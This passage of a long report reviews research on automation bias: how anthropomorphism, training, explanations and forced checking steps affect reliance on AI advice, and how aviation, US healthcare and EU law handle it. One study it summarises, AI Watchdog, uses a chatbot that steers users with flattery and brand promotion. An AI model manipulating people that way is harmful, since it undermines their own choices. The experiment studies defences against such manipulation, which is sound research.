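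Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, tested the effect of exposure. According to one of the researchers in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), they ran four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read examples of a chatbot's answers, and others chatted with it. Even brief exposure made people attribute more intelligence to the chatbot and, in some of the experiments, more feelings. People who had used chatbots more in the past also attributed more mind to them overall.

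Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. The researchers think this happened because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the examples included humour and creative answers.

### Three weeks with a companion

A study that follows the same adults for several weeks should be able to settle whether the early rise lasts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came close to this. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had been assigned the chatbot, and they rated how human it seemed on days 7, 14 and 21.

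The published analysis reports how these ratings relate to other things, such as how much a person wanted company on the first day, but it does not test whether the ratings rose or fell. People who wanted more company saw the chatbot as more human (a correlation of 0.40 with their average rating), and this held in all three weeks. The correlation would be the same if everyone's rating had fallen by a point. Participants also gave no rating on day 1, before they had used Replika, so the data could not show an early rise.

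The trial supports part of the theory by Epley and colleagues, because wanting company predicted anthropomorphism. Loneliness did not predict it, and neither did trouble with other children in the study of Cozmo, so having few friends apparently need not incline a person to treat a machine as one.

The word-game players also attributed some mental states to their games, which suggests that some answers to such questionnaires are loose or playful.

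### What could reconcile the findings

The type of system may explain some of the conflict. Cozmo has a limited set of games and movements, and a child can learn most of them in a few weeks. In Lemaignan's model, anthropomorphism falls because the user learns to predict the machine. An LLM can keep producing output its user has never seen, and its developer may replace it with a better version before the user has learned to predict the old one. If predictability causes the decline, anthropomorphism may take far longer to fall with an LLM, or may never fall.

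Guingrich and Graziano review two studies that relate loosely to the idea that experience makes AI seem less human. In one, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and felt less drawn to it as the weeks passed. In the other, people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for social and emotional conversations became more attached over five weeks. However, people can feel attached to a chatbot without attributing a mind to it, and the two groups used their chatbots differently.

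What people use AI for seems to matter at least as much as the type of system. When Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how often they used three kinds of AI, those who often used social apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. How often people used ordinary chatbots, including ChatGPT itself, made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for use of the other kinds. The earlier link between frequent use and attributing consciousness to AI may therefore have come partly from people who also used AI for company. An accountant who asks an LLM about tax rules every day may learn something different about it from someone who tells it about their evening.

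Length of use can explain why the brief experiments and the Cozmo study had different results, since the experiments would capture the early rise. It can't explain why frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT in 2023, about eight months after its release, unless their attributions had settled at a high level or were still near their peak.

Those surveys may also reflect self-selection, because someone who suspects that ChatGPT is conscious may find it fascinating and use it more. In the Replika trial, people who started with positive attitudes to AI saw the chatbot as more human, so attitudes can come before use. Self-selection would also explain how frequent users could attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT in the first of the two surveys about it, even though the average score fell from 25.6 out of 100 in July 2023 to 21.5 a year later, when many more people were familiar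 with chatbots. If use itself raised the score, we might expect the average to rise. Colombatto and colleagues think the fall is more likely due to differences between the samples.

Purpose and self-selection seem the most convincing explanations, but nobody has tested them against each other. A good trial would randomly assign people to use an LLM for work, for company or not at all, and ask them about the LLM's intelligence and feelings before they started and every month for a year. So far, there is some evidence that use makes toy robots seem less human, but very little that it does the same for LLMs, which seem *more* human after a first encounter.

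### A colleague and a calculator

Even if experience clearly made AI seem less human, that would not necessarily reduce automation bias. Imagine two operators who use the same decision aid, which is wrong in 10% of cases. One sees it as a bright, well-meaning but sometimes careless colleague, while the other sees it as a calculator that has no mind and never makes mistakes.

The operator who sees the AI as a calculator anthropomorphises it less than the one who sees it as a colleague, but also checks it less. With the costs from the earlier traffic-light example, the operator who sees a colleague finds every check worth making and lets 20 errors through in 1,000 cases. The operator who sees a calculator expects no errors, so does not check and accepts all 100 errors.

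Two more operators make the reason easier to see.

| | Expects mistakes | Expects no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees something like a person** | A careless colleague: checks | A brilliant specialist: defers |
| **Sees a machine** | An unreliable fuel gauge: checks | A calculator: accepts |

Whether operators check an AI's output depends on whether they expect it to make errors, not on how human it seems to them. A course that teaches people that AI is "only a machine" makes it seem less human. If the course also leads them to expect fewer errors, because they think of machines as exact, it will make over-reliance worse.

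The example assumes that seeing a person in the machine has no effect of its own, but it might. People who see the machine as a colleague may find it rude to double-check its work, or may feel that it shares the responsibility. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid followed more of its wrong instructions. The thought experiment shows only that less anthropomorphism *can* go with more over-reliance, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

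### The belief that machines are objective

People sometimes trust a machine more than a person. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of Expert Systems*, found that people judged the same advice to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer rather than a person. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, studied a similar rule of thumb, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. In their experiment, 160 participants booking flights were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who believed more strongly in the rule were the most willing to give them to the machine.

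These experiments compare a machine with a person, whereas the two operators have the same machine but picture it differently. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 470 people, is closer to that situation. The companion video led people to attribute more cognitive and emotional capacities to LLMs than the other groups did. But these people trusted LLMs' outputs the least, at 4.31 out of 7, while those who watched the tool video trusted them the most, at 4.77.

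The tool video covered tasks that LLMs are suited to, so it may have raised trust by describing their strengths rather than by making them seem less human. Trust reported on a questionnaire is also a poor guide to behaviour. Still, we would expect the tool video to raise trust if people associate tools with reliability and companions with moods.

### Whether people who see a mind take more advice

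Colombatto and colleagues measured behaviour as well as attitudes. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice presented as ChatGPT's choice and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had done the task before, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT changed their answers to match its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it did so slightly less often. The data gave strong evidence that people who attributed more consciousness to it did not follow its advice more often.

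People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice no more often. Researchers who had asked only about trust would have concluded that believing AI is conscious leads to over-reliance.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take intelligence as a sign of accuracy and emotion as a sign of bias or unpredictability. If so, an AI that seems to have feelings would look less reliable, more like a careless colleague. They also note that the result might reverse for advice about relationships or mental health, where people could see the ability to feel as a qualification.

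The experiment measures how far the advice swayed people, not whether they relied on it appropriately. Participants got 62.7% of the questions right alone, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Because each question had two possible answers and these accuracies were so similar, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements, and always switching would have produced about the same score as never switching. Participants' accuracy barely changed, ending at 63.1%. They had no feedback on whether the advice was right. People who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent were easier to sway, but on average this did not make them less accurate in this task.

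The researchers did not experimentally change anyone's beliefs, so something else may also explain the link. For instance, people who know little about geography might both admire ChatGPT's knowledge and have more reason to take its advice.

### A video that changed reliance without changing beliefs

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs with the videos and then recorded how often they gave the same answer as Theta. The companion video again made LLMs seem to have more developed minds, but it had no detectable effect on reliance.

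| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| LLMs as machines | 75.1% |
| LLMs as tools | 74.4% |
| LLMs as companions | 76.6% |

The machine video did affect how people responded to answers that contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might say that people can dive at a sunken city and then add that the authorities have banned diving there. Across all groups, people agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was wider in the machine group, where people agreed with 87.3% and 57.1%.

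This result may not support the second claim, because the machine video made people more alert to a warning sign apparently without making LLMs seem less human. In the first experiment, the machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on the mental capacities that people attributed to LLMs. The companion video did change those beliefs, but it did not change reliance. The machine video more likely worked as a short lesson in AI literacy. A person who has just learned how an LLM puts a sentence together may be less surprised that it can contradict itself, and quicker to notice.

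The greater caution could not have improved people's scores. Chen and colleagues made half of the inconsistent answers and half of the consistent ones wrong, so a contradiction was no clue to whether an answer was wrong. In ordinary use, self-contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, so the same caution would be useful. People were no better at spotting wrong answers that sounded coherent. They agreed with Theta 79.7% of the time when it was wrong and 70.7% of the time when it was right, though the difference was not quite significant.

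The video's effect may also be hard to reproduce with ordinary messages. In Stone's survey, news stories that described LLMs in human terms or as computation did not change the mental capacities people attributed to LLMs. Chen and colleagues measured reliance within minutes of showing the video, on trivia questions with nothing at stake.

### The case for discouraging personification

Earlier research gives more support to the idea that people trust human-like machines too much. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people who anthropomorphised a machine more also trusted it more, whether it was a robot doing arithmetic, a shopping chatbot or an AI that classified images. People also trust self-driving vehicles more when the vehicles have a name, a gender and a voice, although these features don't improve the driving. A designer could therefore raise trust in a poor system by giving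 it a friendly voice.

Colombatto and colleagues cite de Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that people's trust held up better after errors when the agent seemed human. An operator who sees the aid as an infallible calculator has to change their mind after one obvious mistake, and may then reject even its good advice, while an operator who sees it as a colleague may forgive the mistake and carry on as before. So seeing the aid as a calculator could be more dangerous until it starts to fail, and seeing it as a colleague could be more dangerous afterwards.

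Much of this evidence concerns stated trust. Colombatto and colleagues also point to a study in which making an agent more human-like affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on how accurate the advice was.

Armed forces have a particular reason to worry, because their personnel can spend months with the same machine in dangerous conditions. Lemaignan and colleagues mention reports by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that soldiers sometimes named their PackBot, a small military robot, and insisted on having it repaired instead of replaced. Such a bond could make a unit reluctant to risk its robot, but the soldiers wouldn't necessarily believe the robot if it reported a road clear of bombs. An officer who thinks of a targeting aid as a colleague, however, might assume that it has weighed the presence of civilians, as a human would, when it has only matched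 an image to a category.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists avoiding personifying AI among the guiding principles of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool and to keep responsibility with the humans who design and use it.

This advice does not depend on any of the experiments if it is meant as a rule about responsibility. If an airline says that its AI "decided" to change a route, it becomes harder to ask which person approved the software or accepted its suggestion. The advice has much weaker support as a remedy for automation bias. People who attributed more feelings to an LLM did not take more of its advice, while people who attributed more intelligence to it did, and a pilot can think a tool is extremely intelligent without thinking it is a person.

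Wording may matter too. A pilot who is told that an AI is just a tool might assume it is as dependable as an altimeter. A briefing that names the tool's typical errors, and the instruments that would reveal them, would make that misunderstanding less likely.

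## Procedures that make people check before they accept

A pilot who knows a tool's typical errors, and which instruments would reveal them, still has to look at those instruments. The main objection to informing users is that people often over-rely on a machine because checking takes effort and attention, whatever they believe about it. If this is right, it casts doubt on two assumptions behind informing users, that over-reliance comes largely from false beliefs and that correcting those beliefs changes what people do under real workload.

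*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that fits the objection. A lesson made people warier of AI as a source of information and lowered their general trust in it, but did not reduce how much false AI-generated content influenced their reasoning.

If effort is the problem, designers have to change the task. They can make checking easier or use cognitive forcing, a step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting the machine's answer.

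### When a correction takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the randomised experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, is the largest test of effort as a cause. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

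They randomly varied three things:

- **Extra work:** some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.
- **First impressions:** the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** some people could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

People who had to enter the right figure corrected the AI less often and accepted more of its errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The experiment is good evidence that effort makes people accept more of the AI's figures, but not that it makes their decisions worse overall.

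Participants who found an error also had to enter the right figure. Some may have noticed that a figure was wrong but marked it as correct to avoid this extra work, and no lesson about AI would have helped them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those marked as wrong.

The second main result was that participants with more favourable attitudes to AI and automation let more errors through and were less accurate. These attitudes were measured a week before the task, when 1,230 of the participants answered six questions. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough extra errors to do better overall. Attitudes cannot be randomly assigned, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways, although the link remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

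Under the checking rule, a person may skip a check because the AI seems unlikely to be wrong or because the check takes too much effort, and both reasons can easily apply at once.

Two other findings from the experiment complicate both accounts. Three wrong figures at the start did not make people more careful with the next seven, whereas in the Berlin simulation a single early failure had reduced errors. Perhaps many of Beck's participants never noticed the early errors and so could not learn from them. Some errors were also hard to recognise even for people who looked. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. Someone who doesn't understand those rules would gain little from being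 made to look again.

### When checking becomes easier

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues separate effort from belief more clearly. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 170 people worked on small and medium mazes and another 170 on large ones. Without the highlighted route, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The same people used the same AI for both sizes, and it had made one mistake at each size during practice. The difference is therefore easier to explain by the effort of solving a bigger maze than by a general belief about the AI.

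Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help. In a large maze, following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall takes far less work than finding the exit. Explanations that were harder to use, such as a route written as a string of directions ("left, up, right, up"), reduced over-reliance less.

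Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers, but the bonus in Beck's experiment had no effect. That bonus was small and went only to the top tenth of participants, so many may have thought they couldn't win it.

The mazes suit explanations well because a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. An explanation of a diagnosis rarely gives a doctor proof like that. It may be impossible to make most real advice this easy to check, which is why forcing people to think is worth considering instead.

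### Thinking before seeing the advice

Once people have seen a suggestion, it can pull their own judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures that might weaken this pull:

- **Deciding first:** the person gives an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change it.
- **Waiting:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
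- **Asking:** the suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

In the experiment, 199 US adults looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. For comparison, some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a warning when its confidence was low. Each person tried two of the designs.

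The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did far worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the suggestion over simply delaying it.

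People did 19 points better on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. This effect is more selective than that of a general warning, and it would be useful wherever following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Other studies of deciding first are harder to interpret. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how eye doctors view such procedures, describes an experiment in which people diagnosed X-rays either with the AI's opinion in view or before seeing it. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful, but that alone doesn't show they relied on it more appropriately. People who decide first can also still make errors, as some of the medical students in Hayden's study did.

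Unlike a delay, the procedure leaves a record of what the person first thought, so a hospital that later learns the true diagnosis can count how often the AI led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

Accountability gives people a reason to check, because they expect to have to justify their performance, and it adds no step to the task. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

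*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat, using a decision aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-type flight scenarios to pilots trained on modern cockpits, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Commercial pilots already answer to their employer and passengers for every flight, so an experimenter can probably add little accountability. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), people who felt more accountable checked the automation more,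 but this is only a correlation. Conscientious people may simply feel more accountable and also check more.

Reminding users that they are responsible is weaker still. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but replacing each candidate's overall score with ratings on several factors did. This fits the effort account, since separate ratings give a recruiter something specific to compare with the application.

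Accountability can also make people more likely to accept bad advice. Suppose a hospital asks doctors to write a justification when they reject the AI's advice, but not when they accept it. Rejecting the advice then takes extra work, as it did for the participants who had to enter the correct emissions figure, so we should expect doctors to accept more bad advice.

### Forcing people to think about LLM output

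The meals experiment used short suggestions with a single right answer, but an LLM may produce a plan and several pages of text, which take much longer to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an LLM's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft.

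One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions over-relied the least and those who considered changes over-relied the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the other exercise. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. Because the two analyses disagree about the direction of the effect, the experiment offers no good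 evidence that either exercise works better than none.

In interviews, some people who had ignored the plan said or showed that the questions made them go back to it and to the source material. But as with the Berlin students, people who look may still miss what is wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in conversations. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation while steering them towards particular choices with tactics such as flattery and brand promotion. One group had no protection, two were briefed on such tactics beforehand, and two got a live warning when a monitoring program detected a tactic. One of the briefed groups and one of the warned groups also had to write a response.

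People without protection made the choice the chatbot steered them toward 71.7% of the time. Live warnings reduced this to 53.7% among people who did not have to write a response, but had no detectable benefit among those who did. The briefings did not significantly reduce compliance in either group.

The researchers hypothesize that composing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for judging the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention or workload. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from writing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more demanding step must protect people better.

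### What forced steps cost

The most obvious drawback is the time these procedures take. If a doctor reads 100 scans a day and waits 30 seconds for each AI opinion, the waiting adds up to 50 minutes. Doctors can study the scan while they wait, but those who would have studied it anyway gain nothing. A hospital could reduce the delay by requiring doctors to give their own answer first only when a confidence signal marks the AI's output as doubtful. The procedure would then miss any error the signal failed to mark.

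Users may also dislike the procedures that protect them. In the meals experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when its AI was wrong. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that showed the suggestion immediately, but on average they did not rate them significantly worse for liking, trust or difficulty, so the dislike was fairly mild, at least over a 15-minute session.

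To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. For picking the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The inequality appeared in the harder version of the task, which is a concern because professional decisions are usually harder than picking out an ingredient.

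The greatest risk over months is that the step becomes routine. A doctor who must enter a diagnosis to unlock the AI's opinion can type the first one that comes to mind. Claude Code's permission requests are also a forced step, and testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give LLMs in decisions, notes that forced steps may worsen automation bias in some settings. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop paying attention to warnings that come too often. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets also turn careful review into routine acceptance.

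In the meals experiment, each person answered only 12 scored questions with each design, far too few to show whether a step still makes people think after a year.

### Comparing forced checks with training and transparency

To find out which remedy works best, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training, transparency, a forced step or none of these, and give them all the same task and the same AI. They would also need a group without AI, a realistic mix of right and wrong advice, and other work for participants to do at the same time. They would have to weigh any benefit against the hours spent on a course or the seconds spent on each forced step. A second test some months later would show whether the effect of the training had faded or the step had become routine.

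Measuring reliance in such a trial is awkward because the usual method, asking people for their own answers before showing them the AI's advice, imposes a forcing procedure on every group. The researchers would instead have to use the group without AI to estimate how people would have answered unaided. They would also need almost 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%, if each person received only one piece of wrong advice.

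No study appears to have made this comparison. The meals experiment compared explanations alone with explanations plus forcing, so it shows what forcing adds to transparency, but it did not test training. *AI Watchdog* comes closer because it compared a briefing with live warnings and tested each with and without a forced step. But the chatbot was steering people at every decision the researchers scored, so anyone who rejected all its suggestions would have had a perfect result.

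## How aviation, healthcare and AI law require informed and trained users

Regulators cannot wait for such a trial before deciding what users of automation must know, and their requirements differ widely. A US airline pilot must show an examiner that they can handle a particular aircraft when its systems fail, whereas a US doctor can generally start using an AI diagnostic aid without any training in it. EU law requires employers to support their staff in learning about AI but does not require staff to pass a test.

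### Pilots qualify on one type of aircraft

In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to command a jet or any large aircraft. The rating covers a single type, such as the Boeing 777. To earn it, pilots study the aircraft's systems, practise in a simulator and pass a practical test. At an airline, they then carry passengers under the supervision of an experienced captain, as the Asiana pilot was doing when he crashed at San Francisco.

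When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA grades the extra training pilots need on five levels. The lowest level can be a handout that pilots read by themselves, and the highest is close to a complete new course. The accuracy of the grade depends on how well the FAA understands what has changed. Pilots of the previous 737 could move to the 737 MAX after a short computer-based course that left out MCAS. After two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA made simulator training compulsory.

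Airline pilots also return to the simulator, typically every six to twelve months. Since 2019, US airlines have had to include in this training recovery from a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, which is how the loss of Air France Flight 447 began. The Berlin experiments tested this kind of exposure to failures, but pilots repeat it throughout their careers. Its main weakness is that pilots who know the syllabus can often guess which failure is coming, whereas on a real flight they would first have to notice it.

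The FAA also wants pilots to keep their manual skills. In a 2013 safety alert, it reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Its 2022 advisory circular *Flightpath Management* treats automation as one of several ways to control the aircraft's path, and holds pilots responsible for that path whether the automation is on or off. The circular recommends that airlines train pilots in monitoring as well as in hand flying, but it is not binding, and airlines can use other methods. In the checking rule, hand flying keeps *q* high, because a pilot who regularly controls the speed is more likely to recognise when the automation has stopped doing so.

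### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system therefore collects reports of near misses that crash investigators would not hear about. It can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots had it and didn't report it.

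A report also has to contain the right details. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the crash did not record in the aircraft's log that the stick shaker had kept going or that they had used the cutout switches. So neither the engineers nor the next crew had that information.

The EU AI Act leaves the detailed rules for AI in aircraft to aviation law, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing them. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers AI that assists a person or works with one as a team. It sets requirements for testing the AI and for human factors, such as how the system presents its output. EASA intends to adapt these requirements to particular areas of aviation in a later proposal. If it succeeds, pilots will train on AI that a regulator has already assessed, as they do with an autopilot.

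### What US healthcare discloses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. The maker must supply instructions and warnings, and draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that these also state that the device uses AI, how well it performed and its known limitations.

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from this review. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can independently examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Congress thus assumed that people who can see the reasons for advice will use them to check it. The experiments on explanations only weakly support that assumption.

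The rules for medical devices based on generative AI, which includes LLMs, are unsettled. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on the devices' "unique risks" (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). By October, groups representing hospitals and doctors were lobbying the agency to make developers responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

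A separate US rule covers predictive tools in patient-record software, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software. Since January 2025, certified products that come with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, including who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks.

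In October 2026 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement. The US Government Accountability Office's review of the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this change ends federal audits of how developers monitor model drift, a change in a model's performance over time. As the traffic-light example showed, drift can make a reliable signal misleading without any visible change.

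ONC's final rule kept the removal of the AI disclosures but dropped or softened other parts of the original proposal. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described the final rule as significantly scaled back.

### Labels that nobody seemed to read

ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the 31 facts while caring for patients. ONC found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of the disclosures. It had once estimated that the disclosures would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it now saw no sign of those benefits.

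The lack of public evidence is a weak argument by itself. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and the developers who objected to it are the ones best placed to count how often users opened the disclosed information. In the same document, ONC used detailed 2024 usage figures from three large developers to defend removing another feature, but those figures predate the AI disclosures.

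ONC's point about clinicians is more convincing. Like an overall accuracy figure, the facts are the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use them to tell which alert is wrong.

But the information was also meant for readers other than clinicians. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. A purchasing committee has days to check whether a sepsis model was tested on patients like its own, while a doctor on a night shift may have seconds. A hospital can therefore use the information to reject a bad model, even if the information does nothing to prevent automation bias at the bedside.

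Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into their contracts and ask for them again whenever a model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

The commentary also advises hospitals to record how often staff override AI, and gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved.

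Those reviewers did not accept everything the AI recommended. But the figures don't show whether the other 16 requests deserved approval, or whether anyone looked for mistakes among the 62 the AI had approved. An override rate measures automation bias only if someone also finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### The training clinicians must have

No general federal rule appears to require US clinicians to train on AI before using it. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, co-published voluntary guidance that includes training staff on AI tools. Each hospital can require a course and decide what it covers.

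US medicine regulates training more strictly in mammography. Federal rules require radiologists to read at least 960 mammograms every two years to keep their qualification. They must also complete eight hours of training before working independently with a new type of breast imaging, such as 3D mammography. These requirements resemble a pilot's recurrent practice and type rating. AI that suggests how to read a mammogram can pull a radiologist towards a wrong answer, but it does not trigger the eight-hour requirement because it is not a new type of imaging.

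More hours of training would not necessarily solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, and flawed AI advice still lowered their scores. Pilots also have to demonstrate what they can do when a system fails, and the physicians' certificates were not evidence of that ability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, which use them in their work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic aid is a deployer. Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI used in hiring.

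| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | All | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, when it may fail and how to interpret its output | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it and override or stop it | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
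| 26 | Deployers | Follow the instructions and assign trained, competent people with authority to oversee the system | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 and that they took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes delayed the duties to 2027 and 2028. The 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. The 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

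The amendments also weakened Article 4, which originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by AI Campus, a German learning platform. AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic.

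Article 4 is now easier for a small company to comply with, but an employer can satisfy it by offering a reasonable course, even if some staff learn little. An airline, by contrast, must ground pilots who fail their training.

Article 26 is stricter about the people who oversee high-risk systems. They must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support from their employer. Authority matters because a trained nurse who spots a wrong risk score can do little if hospital policy requires her to follow it. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a number of training hours or require a test in which the system gives wrong advice.

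### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard the output or stop the system.

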